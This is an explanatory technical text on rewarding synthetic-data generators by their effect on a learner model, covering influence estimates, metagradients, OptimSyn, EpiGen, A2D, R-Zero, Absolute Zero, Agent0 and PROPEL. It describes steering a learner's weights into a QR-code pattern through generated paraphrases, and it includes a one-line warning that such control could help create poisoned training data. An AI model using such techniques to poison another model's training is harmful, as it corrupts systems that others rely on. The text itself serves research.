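Let $\phi$ be the learner's parameters, $\ell(x)$ its loss on a training text $x$, and $L$ its loss on the target data, such as the held-back film reviews. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta \nabla \ell(x)$. As with AC-ODM's reward for whole domains, a small step lowers the target loss by approximately

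$$L(\phi) - L(\phi - \eta \nabla \ell(x)) \approx \eta\, \nabla L \cdot \nabla \ell(x).$$

The simplest estimate of a text's influence is the dot product of two gradients, one of the loss on the text and one of the loss on the target data. It is positive when the gradients point in similar directions, so a step that lowers the loss on the text also lowers the loss on the target. The estimate takes one gradient calculation per text, plus one for the target data, whose gradient can be reused for every text.

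Suppose the learner has two parameters, the target gradient is $(2, 1)$ and the learning rate is 0.1. The last column of the table shows the true change when the target loss is half the squared distance from the best parameters.

| Review | Gradient | Dot product with target | Predicted fall in loss | Actual fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| B | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | −0.025 |
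| C | (−2, 1) | −3 | −0.3 | −0.325 |

Review A helps, C hurts, and B makes almost no difference. The predictions are accurate because the step is small. With a learning rate of 4, the formula predicts that A will lower the loss by 12, although the loss is only 2.5 before the step. Instead, the step overshoots and the loss rises by 4.

The formula also assumes SGD, while most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Adam's first step depends only on the signs of the gradient, so review B moves the parameters along $(-1, 1)$ instead of $(-1, 2)$, and the dot product with the target is −1 instead of 0. An estimate that ignores the optimiser would therefore rate the review as neutral when it does harm under Adam.

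### Differentiating through the learner's training

A single step also leaves out how the training texts interact. Thrush and colleagues take these interactions into account in their Dataset Policy Gradient. The reward for each text is its metagradient. If $w_i$ is the weight of text $x_i$ in the learner's loss, and all weights are 1 during training, this is

$$r_i = \left.\frac{\partial\, \Phi(\mathcal{A}(w, D))}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=1}.$$

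If the learner takes one SGD step, the metagradient reduces to the dot product above, apart from a small difference in where the target gradient is evaluated. With 96 steps, the calculation runs backwards through all of them, so it includes how an early text changes what the learner gains from later ones.

In each round of the experiments, the generator paraphrases each article in a batch of Wikipedia articles several times. A fresh copy of the learner trains on all the paraphrases together, and one backward calculation gives every paraphrase its own reward. GRPO then compares the rewards of paraphrases of the same article.

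The derivative with respect to a weight is a suitable reward because changing the generator resembles changing the weights. Suppose the generator's parameters move slightly from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$. Text $x_i$ is now $\pi_\theta(x_i)/\pi_{\theta_0}(x_i)$ times as likely as before. Instead of sampling a new dataset, one can keep the old texts and use this ratio as the weight of each. The derivative of the ratio at $\theta_0$ is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_i)$, so by the chain rule

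$$\nabla_\theta \Phi \approx \sum_i r_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_i).$$

This is the REINFORCE update with $r_i$ as the reward for text $i$.

The two datasets are not quite equivalent. If a review becomes twice as likely, a new dataset contains two copies on average, but sometimes none and sometimes four. The reweighted dataset always has one copy that counts double. The learner's average update is the same in both cases, while the noise around it differs. Thrush and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the generator's gradient is of order

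$$\eta^{1/4} B^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\eta T},$$

where $B$ is the learner's batch size and $T$ its number of training steps. The error is small when batches are large and the learning rate is low enough that many steps still add up to little movement. Larger batches shrink only the first term.

The proof assumes that the generator's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, that the measure is bounded and smooth, and that the learner trains with SGD on a smooth, convex loss, with some noise in every direction. Neural network losses are not convex, and the successful experiments used Adam and GRPO, whereas the theorem assumes SGD and the plain policy gradient. The theorem makes the method plausible, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

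### Pictures in the weights, a new language and an identifier

Thrush and colleagues chose unusual goals to test how precisely generated text can control a learner. In one experiment, they rewarded the generator for text that would change a 21-by-21 patch of GPT-2's output weights in the pattern of a QR code. Weights that rose during training were one colour, and weights that fell were the other. Each of the 200 generator updates used 98,304 paraphrases. After 96 steps of ordinary training on the final generator's paraphrases, the changes in GPT-2's patch formed a scannable code.

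A smaller picture, the number 67 in 42 pixels, allowed more comparisons. Only the version with Adam and metagradients through all 96 steps reproduced every pixel, and it needed a second run with different articles. Versions that used SGD, or that differentiated through only one or 8 steps, made errors. The paraphrases still looked like ordinary Wikipedia paraphrases. But when the goal was to shrink the output weights, the generator produced strings of unrelated words, because that measure doesn't depend on readability.

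The next experiments used goals whose effect on the text is easier to recognise. The learner and the generator were both versions of Llama 3.2 Instruct, and the measure was the learner's loss on German, Spanish, French or Italian translations of story passages from LAMBADA, a public collection. The articles and the prompt were in English, and the prompt did not mention translation. The learner took a single training step in each round. After 120 updates, the generator was writing in the target language. For Spanish, its samples became English stories before they switched to Spanish.

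Simpler rewards failed to produce this result reliably. Thrush and colleagues tried rewarding each paraphrase based on its similarity to the target passages, its edit distance from them, or the output of a language classifier. With the classifier as reward, the generator did learn to write in Spanish, but its samples eventually became endless repetitions of "en el año". Neither metagradients computed with SGD nor a single reward for the whole training set taught the generator to write in the right language.

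To check whether the text was useful beyond one step, the researchers trained new copies of the learner on 10 million tokens from each generator. The table shows perplexity on test passages, where lower is better.

| Training text | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 | 89.2 | 129.3 |
| Untrained generator | 141.0 | 218.4 | 97.3 | 145.0 |
| Single reward per dataset | 132.0 | 228.6 | 96.7 | 138.4 |
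| Language-classifier reward | 127.7 | 368.0 | 91.2 | 211.2 |
| Metagradients with SGD | 98.7 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 86.9 |
| Metagradients with Adam | 64.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 43.1 |
| Real LAMBADA passages | 43.8 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

The SGD version's generator never switched to the right language, but its text still lowered perplexity in all four languages, by almost three quarters in Spanish. The single reward gave almost no improvement in any language. Training on the Adam generator's Spanish text also lowered the perplexity of the base version of Llama 3.2, which was not used to compute the rewards, from 163.0 to 20.2. That version is closely related to the one that was used, so this is a mild test of transfer.

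Training directly on the real passages gave the best results in every language. Anyone who has the passages needed to compute this reward could train on them instead, so the experiment shows that the reward can control a generator more than it shows a better way to teach a model Spanish.

The hardest goal was to lower the learner's loss on a UUID, an identifier of 32 random-looking characters that appeared nowhere in the generator's initial output. After 109 updates, one sample consisted of zeros and hyphens in roughly the layout of an identifier. A hundred updates later, the samples contained a full identifier, and Thrush and colleagues report that the generator had learned the target. Text that only resembles the identifier probably lowers the learner's loss on it a little, which would let reinforcement learning reach the target gradually. With SGD or a single reward, the generator never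 produced any part of the string more often than at the start.

Poor tuning probably does not explain why SGD failed, because Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates for it and did not tune the rate for Adam. The optimiser mattered even when the learner took only one step, as in the review B example. Thrush and colleagues warn that the same degree of control could help someone create poisoned training data.

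### Influence as a reward for rubrics

*Optimsyn* applies the one-step estimate, which takes less compute, to question–answer pairs about medicine or the humanities. Reinforcement learning trains only the rubric writer, Qwen3-8B, which lists criteria that a good question and answer about a given source document should meet. A frozen generator with 235 billion parameters then uses the document and the rubric to write one pair. The generator can therefore be a model that is too large to train or available only as a paid service.

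For each document the rubric writer produces five rubrics, which lead to five pairs. The influence of a pair $z$ is

$$\eta \cos\big(\nabla L,\ \Gamma(z)\big),$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the learner's loss on a set of target questions and $\Gamma(z)$ is the direction in which Adam would move the learner after seeing $z$. The general formula adds this up over several saved versions of the learner. Adam's direction depends on past gradients, so the researchers first train the learner briefly on a tenth of the initial synthetic data. The cosine measures only direction, which keeps a few pairs with very large updates from dominating, but it also means that a pair which barely changes the learner can score as high as one that changes it a lot.

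OptimSyn then rescales the influence scores within each batch to run from 0 to 1. The penalty $\lambda$ for an invalid pair is 0.1, so a pair that fails the automatic checks scores only slightly lower than the least useful valid pair in the batch.

The learner, an 8-billion-parameter base model, averaged 45.3% on six medical tests before training and 53.4% after training on OptimSyn's pairs. A base model has not learned to follow instructions, so almost any question–answer data would produce some of that gain. *Optimsyn* gives a fairer comparison by keeping the procedure the same and changing only the signal that trains the rubric writer and selects the pairs. The table shows averages over the same six tests.

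| Signal | Average |
|---|---|
| Similarity to educational web text | 47.8 |
| Quality ratings from a language model (QuRating) | 48.5 |
| Combined ratings of professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness | 50.1 |
| Influence on the learner | 53.4 |

Using the learner's estimated gain thus improved the average by more than three points over the best general measure of quality. However, one of the six tests is not independent, because the influence scores came from the test questions of MedQA, a medical exam that is also among the reported results. Without MedQA, the averages for the last two rows are 52.3 and 49.7, which leaves an advantage of 2.6 points. In a separate comparison, OptimSyn also did better than Montessori-Instruct, which uses influence to train the generator itself.

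Influence scores predicted accuracy moderately well. The researchers drew random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 pairs from the synthetic data, trained the learner on each, and fitted a curve to the results. The scores accounted for 57% and 54% of the variation in accuracy. The curve flattened at high scores, where further increases added little accuracy.

The estimate needs a representative set of target questions. With all 1,273 MedQA questions the average was 53.4, and with 800 it was 53.3. With 100 random questions it fell to 46.7, not much above the untrained base model. Choosing the 100 questions to cover many different skills raised it to 50.5. When the target set is small, it therefore helps to check that it covers many skills before running any reinforcement learning.

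Without further training, the rubric writer also guided the creation of data for other learners, which improved Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion on most tests. Its rubrics had become more specific to the source documents, which could help many learners. However, the indirect route adds noise to the reward, because the same rubric can lead to a good or a bad question by chance. *Optimsyn* reports that training can become unstable when there are few rubrics per document to compare.

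### Rewarding progress on earlier synthetic text

The methods so far require target data. EpiGen, the generation method that Su and colleagues developed alongside EpiSelect, does without it and instead rewards the generator when the learner gets better at predicting text that the generator has already written. The reward for a batch is

$$r_t = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \big(\log P_t(x) - \log P_{t-1}(x)\big),$$

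where $\mathcal{B}$ is a buffer of past synthetic text that includes the new batch, and $P_{t-1}$ and $P_t$ are the learner's probabilities before and after training on that batch. The sum approximates the gain in epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure that EpiSelect also maximises.

In each round of EpiGen, the generator writes 32 texts of 512 tokens. The learner takes ten training steps on them, and the reward is the resulting drop in its average loss on these texts and a sample of 16 earlier batches. If the average loss falls from 3.40 to 3.38, all 32 texts share a reward of 0.02. Measuring this change directly avoids the need for a gradient approximation, but it doesn't show which of the 32 texts lowered the loss. The generator is trained with REINFORCE, using a moving average of past rewards as the baseline.

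The buffer reduces the reward a generator can get from simple tricks. A batch that repeats one sentence is easy to learn but hardly improves the learner's predictions of the varied text in the buffer, and random tokens don't improve them at all. Su and colleagues tested this by training generators with two other rewards. In samples from the generator rewarded for easily predicted text, 47% of the four-token sequences repeated an earlier sequence in the same sample. The generator rewarded using only the learner's loss on the current batch produced samples with a perplexity of 170 under the original GPT-2, compared with 25 for real web text. EpiGen's samples had a perplexity of 58, close to the untrained generator's 63.

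The generator and the learner both started as GPT-2. After 60,000 learner steps, the researchers fine-tuned each learner on seven language tasks from the GLUE benchmark and averaged the scores over three runs.

| Text for the learner | GLUE average | Perplexity on real web text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 24.7 |
| Frozen, untrained generator | 76.0 | 26.6 |
| Reward for predictable text | 75.9 | 32.9 |
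| Reward for loss on current batch | 76.3 | 29.0 |
| EpiGen | 76.7 | 27.4 |

Training on text from the frozen generator raised the average by 2.1 points, and reinforcement learning added another 0.7. Nearly all of that second gain comes from two tasks, CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) and RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). On CoLA, EpiGen scored 41.5 and the frozen generator 38.6, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 2.2 across runs. Su and colleagues call the differences between the generators small compared with the variation between runs.

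In the fourth row, text that was close to noise led to a higher GLUE score than text from the frozen generator, so these scores seem to depend little on the quality of the text. The EpiGen learner also predicted real web text slightly worse than the learner trained on the frozen generator's output. The experiment shows that the buffer keeps generated text reasonably natural, but it does not yet show that the reward makes the text more useful.

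### Questions that expose disagreement with a teacher

In on-policy distillation, a generator needs to write only questions, not correct answers. The learner writes its own answer to each question, and a teacher, usually a stronger model, provides its next-token probabilities at every position of that answer. The learner then shifts its probabilities towards the teacher's. The choice of question matters because it determines which situations the learner encounters, and therefore where the teacher can correct it.

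A2D, the system in *Ask to Distill*, trains a copy of the learner to write such questions. It scores a question by letting the frozen learner answer it once and comparing the two models at each position $t$ of the answer:

$$s_t = \min\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right) \omega_t.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the disagreement, measured as the KL divergence between the teacher's and the learner's probabilities over the 16 most likely tokens of each. The constant $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the 95th percentile of disagreement on questions from the untrained generator. The factor $\omega_t$ is the total probability that the teacher gives to the learner's 16 most likely tokens. It is included because the distillation procedure adjusts only those tokens, so a correction toward any other token can't take effect.

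In one of the paper's examples, the learner treats two letters as a block in a counting problem and then counts three items instead of four. Suppose the learner has only two candidates at this point and gives "three" a probability of 0.7 and "four" 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.8 (these numbers are invented). Then $\delta_t$ is about 1.02 and $\omega_t$ is 0.9, and with $\delta_{\text{ref}} = 2$ the score is 0.46. If the teacher instead puts 95% of its probability on words outside the learner's candidates, $\omega_t$ is 0.05 and the score can't exceed 0.05, however strongly the models disagree.

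The reward for the whole question adds up these scores over an answer of $L$ tokens and applies two discounts:

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{L}} \sum_{t=1}^{L} s_t \times \left(1 - 0.3\,\frac{L}{L_{\max}}\right) \times (1 - \text{share}).$$

Each question loses a share of its reward equal to the fraction of the current batch with similar wording. If 16 of 64 questions form one group, each of them loses a quarter of its reward. Long answers still have an advantage. Before this discount, with an average score of 0.2 per token and a limit of 7,168 tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens earns about 6.1 and one of 2,000 tokens earns about 8.2.

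After 60 updates with GRPO, the generator writes 20,000 questions, and a program removes malformed ones and near-duplicates. The original learner then trains on the rest. The next table shows results, averaged over three runs, for a learner with 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher with 4 billion. The researchers used one of the six mathematics tests, AMC23, to choose which saved version of each learner to report, so the last column excludes it.

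| Source of questions | Six tests | Without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 25.7 | 23.3 |
| Untrained generator | 41.1 | 37.0 |
| Real questions | 43.0 | 37.4 |
| Real questions with most disagreement | 44.1 | 40.1 |
| A2D | 46.2 | 41.0 |
| The teacher itself | 48.4 | 46.6 |

Distillation accounts for most of the improvement, whatever the source of the questions. Training the generator added 5.1 points to the average. A2D beats real questions by 3.2 points, or 3.6 without AMC23. It beats the fifth of real questions with the most disagreement by 2.1 points, but by only 0.9 without AMC23. That smaller lead is uncertain, because four of the five remaining tests have only 30 problems each. A dataset owner with a large collection of real questions could therefore get much of the benefit by filtering it.

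In *Ask to Distill*, A2D also had the highest average for every other pair of learner and teacher. In programming, a learner with 4 billion parameters and a teacher of the same size scored 39.6 with A2D's questions and 34.5 with real ones. With a stronger teacher of 30 billion parameters, the learner's scores dropped to 35.7 and 30.2, so a better teacher does not always teach this learner more.

### Could a stronger model simply write the questions?

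To test whether the reinforcement learning was necessary, the researchers had both the programming learner and its teacher write questions, with and without training on the reward. Without training, the teacher's questions worked better than the learner's on two of three tests. Questions from the trained copy of the learner reached about 35%, 62% and 36%, and neither untrained model's questions did as well across the three tests. Training the teacher on the reward also improved its questions, but they were not consistently better than the trained copy's.

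The teacher in this test had 4 billion parameters, the same number as the learner, so the comparison provides little evidence about a much larger model. The results are also single training curves with no measure of the variation between runs.

In mathematics, removing any one of three parts of the reward (the factor $\omega_t$, the discount for similar wording or the discount for length) lowered accuracy on three competition tests by 2.1 to 6.6 points. Repeating the whole procedure with the improved learner brought almost no further gain. In programming, the average over three tests rose from 40.5 after the first round to 41.0 after the third.

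*Ask to Distill* also checks whether the score predicts learning. The researchers took 1,500 real questions, gave the original learner one update on each, and measured how much closer it came to the teacher on a fixed set of other questions. This improvement had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the average score. The correlation fell to 0.40 after they controlled for answer length, solve rate and the learner's uncertainty, so some of it reflects these simpler properties. Disagreement alone predicted learning nearly as well, with correlations of 0.73 before these controls and 0.39 after. The factor $\omega_t$ may matter more when a generator searches for high scores, because the generator can find questions with extreme but useless disagreement, which are rare among real questions.

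Full training runs gave weaker support. The researchers sorted real questions into five groups by score and trained learners on the same number of tokens from each group. Average accuracy was 41.1% for the lowest-scoring group, 43.5% for the second-highest and 43.1% for the highest.

### What each estimate assumes

| Method | What should improve | Reward goes to | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
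| Dataset Policy Gradient | Any smooth measure of the trained learner | Each text | Small changes in weight predict the effect of changing the generator |
| OptimSyn | Loss on target questions | Each question–answer pair | Gradients from a briefly trained learner stay relevant later in training |
| EpiGen | Loss on earlier synthetic text | Each batch of 32 texts | Progress on synthetic text carries over to other tasks |
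| A2D | Agreement with a teacher | Each question | The teacher is right where the two models disagree |

The estimates also treat repetition differently. Suppose a generator writes ten copies of a useful review with a double negative. OptimSyn's formula compares each copy with the same saved learner, so all ten get full credit, although the tenth teaches almost nothing. In practice, its pairs come from thousands of different documents, which limits repetition. With several training steps, the metagradient measures the value of giving one copy slightly more weight while the learner also trains on the other nine, which is lower. A2D needs its explicit discount because it scores every question with a frozen learner.

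The methods also differ in how well they detect wrong answers. When the target data are correctly labeled, training on a mislabeled review usually pushes the learner away from the correct labels, so the review gets a negative influence score. This gives OptimSyn and the Dataset Policy Gradient a partial check on labels. EpiGen has no such check. A2D has only the teacher, and it counts the teacher's mistakes as useful disagreement along with its corrections. In the 1.7-billion-parameter experiment, the teacher averaged 48.4% on the six mathematics tests, so its guidance on hard problems is often wrong.

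## Rewarding questions of the right difficulty

A reward based on the solve rate needs no gradients, no teacher and no trial update of the learner. The solve rate matters most when the learner also trains with reinforcement learning, because that rate then limits how much the learner can learn from a question.

With GRPO, a question that the learner always or never solves teaches it nothing, because all the advantages are zero. Between these extremes, the rewards vary. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the reward $r$ equals its own square, so at solve rate $p$ its variance is

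$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] - \mathbb{E}[r]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a solve rate $p$ of one half, 0.19 at one quarter and 0.09 at one tenth. GRPO flattens this curve because it divides by the standard deviation, which makes the average size of an advantage $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This average is 1 when four of eight answers are right and 0.66 when only one is. With one right answer, that answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. The learner can therefore learn a lot from hard questions, but only if it solves them at least once. At a true solve rate of one in eight, 34% of groups of eight contain no right answer.

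Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *D2Evo*, both cite a theoretical argument for aiming at one half. It measures what is left to learn by the divergence between the current policy $\pi$ and the best policy $\pi^*$ under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and states that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) \geq \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}.$$

The right-hand side is largest at $p = 1/2$, but the divergence need not be. Since $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi\, e^{r/\beta}$, the divergence is exactly $\log(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}) - p/\beta$. The two expressions nearly agree when the penalty is strong. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the exact value at $p = 1/2$ is 4.3, far below the supposed minimum of 12.5, and the divergence peaks at a solve rate of about 0.1. The argument supports avoiding solve rates near 0 or 1, but it does not show that one half is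 the best target.

Suitable questions also run out as the learner improves. Zhang and colleagues started with about 7,000 real mathematics questions and selected those of medium difficulty for a learner with 4 billion parameters. They used about 1,000 in the first round of training, 300 in the second and 100 in the third. A generator could supply more suitable questions if its reward favours the right difficulty.

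### Three reward curves

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, reward the generator for questions that the learner rarely solves:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1, \\ 1 - p & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The difficulty reward that Sundaram and colleagues compared with SOAR has the same shape. R-Zero uses a symmetric curve with its peak at one half,

$$R = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

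where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the learner's answers that agree with its most common answer. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, define a target band instead. For their system, PROPEL, a question is suitable if the learner solves it one, two or three times in eight attempts:

$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1/8 \leq p \leq 3/8, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

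The table applies the three formulas to eight attempts, treating $\hat{p}$ as if it were the solve rate.

| Right answers out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| PROPEL's band | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's formula gives the highest reward to the hardest questions that the learner solves at all. But a very hard question often gets no right answers, and then its reward is zero. With $n$ attempts at a true solve rate of $p$, the expected reward is $1 - p - (1-p)^n$, which for eight attempts peaks at $p \approx 0.26$. In practice, this curve and PROPEL's band favour similar questions.

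The choice of reward curve changes what the generator learns. Suppose a generator trained with GRPO writes four questions from one prompt, with solve rates of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. R-Zero's formula gives them rewards of 0, 0.5, 1 and 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.415, so the advantages are −0.90, 0.30, 1.51 and −0.90. Training then makes the question that the learner solves half the time much more likely, and the one it solves a quarter of the time slightly more likely.

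Absolute Zero's formula would give the same four questions advantages of −0.96, 1.35, 0.58 and −0.96, with the highest going to the harder of the two middle questions. If the reward depended only on whether a question fell within PROPEL's band, the advantages would be −0.58, 1.73, −0.58 and −0.58, so the question solved half the time would be penalized as much as the impossible one.

*D2Evo* reduces the reward gradually outside such a band. A question earns 1 if its solve rate $p$ lies between $\tau_\ell$ and $\tau_u$, $(p/\tau_\ell)^a$ if it lies below the band, and $((1-p)/(1-\tau_u))^a$ if it lies above, with $a \geq 1$. The published results do not show which reward curve is best, because the systems also differ in their models, tasks and sources of answers.

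### R-Zero: answers by majority vote

R-Zero starts from one language model and makes two copies, a generator and a learner. It uses no existing questions or answers. Each round has three stages:

1. The generator writes mathematics questions, and the frozen learner answers each one ten times. GRPO trains the generator with the reward above, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch.
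2. The trained generator writes 8,000 questions, and the learner again answers each ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Only questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree stay in the dataset.
3. GRPO trains the learner on these questions, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

The next round begins with the improved learner, so the generator has to find new questions that divide its answers.

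The majority answer can be wrong. Suppose five of ten answers to a question are 12, three are 15 and two are something else. The question earns the full reward because $\hat{p} = 0.5$. If the right answer is 15, the true solve rate is 0.3, and the third stage trains the learner towards 12. The filter removes some of these cases, because low agreement often indicates an ambiguous question or an unreliable label. But the reward pushes the generator towards questions where the learner's majority answer is less reliable, and the labels become less accurate from round to round.

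The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. The column for the untrained generator shows the learner's scores after training on questions from a generator that has had no reinforcement learning.

| Learner | Before training | Untrained generator | R-Zero, round 1 | R-Zero, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.58 | 44.36 | 48.06 | 49.07 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.18 | 51.87 | 53.39 | 54.69 |
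| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 27.76 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 37.80 | 38.52 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points in total. Comparing the two middle columns isolates the effect of training the generator, which added 3.7 points for this model, 1.5 for the larger Qwen model, and 0.25 and 0.8 for the two OctoThinker models. Gains also varied by benchmark. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 14.7 points on Minerva and 11.6 on AMC but lost 1.9 on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems.

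In the abstract published at ICLR 2026, Huang and colleagues also report a gain of 7.54 points in general reasoning for Qwen3-4B-Base, but the paper's table of three general benchmarks shows a gain of 4.81 points, from 26.34 to 31.15. *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on a related system, suggests where the larger number comes from. Its "overall" average for R-Zero rises from 27.1 to 34.6, but this average includes the mathematics score and uses a much lower starting score on MMLU-Pro, one of the general benchmarks (37.4 instead of 50.6). When Zhang and colleagues measured the untrained model's MMLU-Pro score themselves, they got 50.4, so the smaller gain is more credible.

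Zhang and colleagues also reran R-Zero with its official code. Three rounds raised the mathematics average of Qwen3-4B-Base from 43.87 to 46.91, about half the published gain, and the average had been higher, at 47.17, after the first round. General reasoning improved by 2.3 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mathematics average fell from 29.35 to 27.08. They propose a competing method and so had less reason to tune R-Zero, but their results suggest that its benefits depend heavily on the model and setup.

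The filter also matters, although it doesn't train the generator. Without it, the first-round mathematics average dropped only from 48.06 to 47.35, but the general average dropped from 30.41 to 24.26. Labelled data was still useful, and training on a labelled mathematics dataset after R-Zero gave a result 2.35 points better than training on that dataset alone.

Results conflict on whether the generator and the learner should be separate models. When Huang and colleagues used one model for both roles, its average score peaked at 47.31 after the first round and fell to 45.57 by the third. In *D2Evo*, however, a shared model averaged 51.35, compared with 49.99 for separate models. Its generator writes variations on real questions, and GPT-5.2 checks the pseudo-labels, which may keep a shared model from reinforcing its own errors. Training only on the real questions lowered *D2Evo*'s average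 to 48.71.

### Agent0: harder questions through a code interpreter

Agent0 keeps R-Zero's difficulty curve but lets the learner run Python code while it works on a question. The generator's reward includes a bonus for questions that lead the learner to use this tool,

$$R_{\text{tool}} = \gamma \min(N, 4),$$

where $N$ is the number of times the learner runs code and $\gamma$ sets the size of the bonus. The cap of four limits the reward for pointless calls. Over three rounds, the average number of calls per question rose from 1.65 to 2.60. The questions also became harder, since the first-round learner's pass rate was 64% on the first set and 51% on the third.

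The interpreter can execute a calculation correctly, but it doesn't check whether the learner chose the right calculation. Agent0 therefore still relies on majority votes for its labels. To limit the damage from wrong labels, it multiplies the learner's advantages by a factor that is smaller when fewer answers to a question agree. For questions with low agreement, it also relaxes GRPO's upper limit on probability increases, so that unusual reasoning can become more likely in fewer training steps.

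The 8-billion-parameter learner's mathematics average rose from 49.2 to 58.2. Access to the interpreter alone accounts for 4 of these 9 points, since the untrained model scored 53.2 with it. R-Zero, which has no interpreter, reached 54.7. Using standard GRPO instead of Agent0's modified version lowered the average by 2 points.

Xia and colleagues report a much larger drop, to 46.8, when they did not train the generator. This result is hard to interpret because 46.8 is well below the same learner's score before any training. In R-Zero's experiments, training on questions from an untrained generator improved the same 8-billion-parameter model by 2.7 points.

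### Code tasks: answers by execution

Absolute Zero avoids majority votes by choosing tasks whose answers a computer can work out. The generator writes a short Python program and an input, and running the program produces the output. Each program can then serve in three kinds of task:

- **Deduction:** the learner sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the learner sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces it. Any input that works counts as right.
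- **Induction:** the learner sees a description and half of a set of input–output pairs, and writes a program that must also reproduce the other half.

Before a task enters training, the system checks that the program runs without errors, uses no packages from a list of risky ones and gives the same output when run twice. The answer key comes from running the program, so it is correct however hard the program is to follow. In R-Zero, by contrast, a question that is too hard for the learner is also likely to have a wrong label. Relying on program execution limits the system to tasks that a program can check.

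One model plays both roles, and it starts with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. During training, the generator's prompt includes some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to produce something different. A version based on Qwen2.5-7B-Coder improved from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, although it was trained only on code.

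Absolute Zero's overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, but the two were trained from different starting models. When both methods started from the general Qwen2.5-7B model, training on 57,000 human-written mathematics problems gave an average of 48.6, and Absolute Zero gave 46.8.

Zhao and colleagues used the general model to test the parts of their method.

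| Version | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| No earlier tasks in the generator's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| Generator not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full method | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Training the generator by reinforcement learning with the difficulty reward contributed only 1.4 of the method's 7 points of improvement. Showing the generator earlier tasks in its prompt added 3.0 points.

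In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite this result as a reason to leave the generator untrained. Their generator, a 120-billion-parameter model, writes a coding problem, and the same model at a lower reasoning setting attempts it. They then give the generator the solve rate and sample solutions and instruct it to make the problem harder or easier. In one problem, which was to count the combinations of dice with a given total, 87.5% of attempts succeeded. Adding a limit on the number of dice lowered this to 25%.

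Sancaktar and colleagues normally estimate a problem's solve rate from 32 attempts, because estimates from eight were too noisy. At a true solve rate of one half, the standard error is 18 percentage points with eight attempts and 9 with 32. Adding 20,000 generated problems to 25,000 real ones improved coding results for three learners without extending the training. The researchers did not compare their generator with one trained on a difficulty reward.

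### PROPEL: predicting difficulty without attempts

Repeated attempts are practical for short programs, but a single attempt at repairing real software can take tens of minutes, because the learner has to explore the code, edit it and run tests. Training a generator on thousands of tasks, with several attempts at each, would take an impractical amount of computation. In PROPEL, the learner makes all its attempts before the generator's training begins.

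The untrained generator writes a pool of tasks, and the learner attempts each one. A task gets a positive label if its solve rate falls in the target band. A frozen copy of the generator then reads every task, and the system records the copy's activations, the internal numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. A small classifier called a probe learns to predict each task's label from these activations.

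During reinforcement learning, the probe takes the place of the learner. With $\ell(x)$ for the probe's raw score before conversion to a probability, the reward is

$$R(x) = \begin{cases} -0.2 & \text{if task } x \text{ is invalid,} \\ \ell(x) & \text{if it is valid.} \end{cases}$$

Each reward now requires one pass through the frozen copy of the model and a validity check, such as running the program. Because the copy is frozen, the generator has to change the task to raise its reward and can't do so by changing its own activations.

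Wolf and colleagues tested PROPEL on mathematics problems, on induction tasks in Absolute Zero's format, and on software bugs. To create each bug, a model with 27 billion parameters edits a real Python project so that at least one test fails. Another copy of the model then tries to repair the project. To save time, they allowed only three attempts per bug and counted a bug as suitable if some but not all attempts succeeded.

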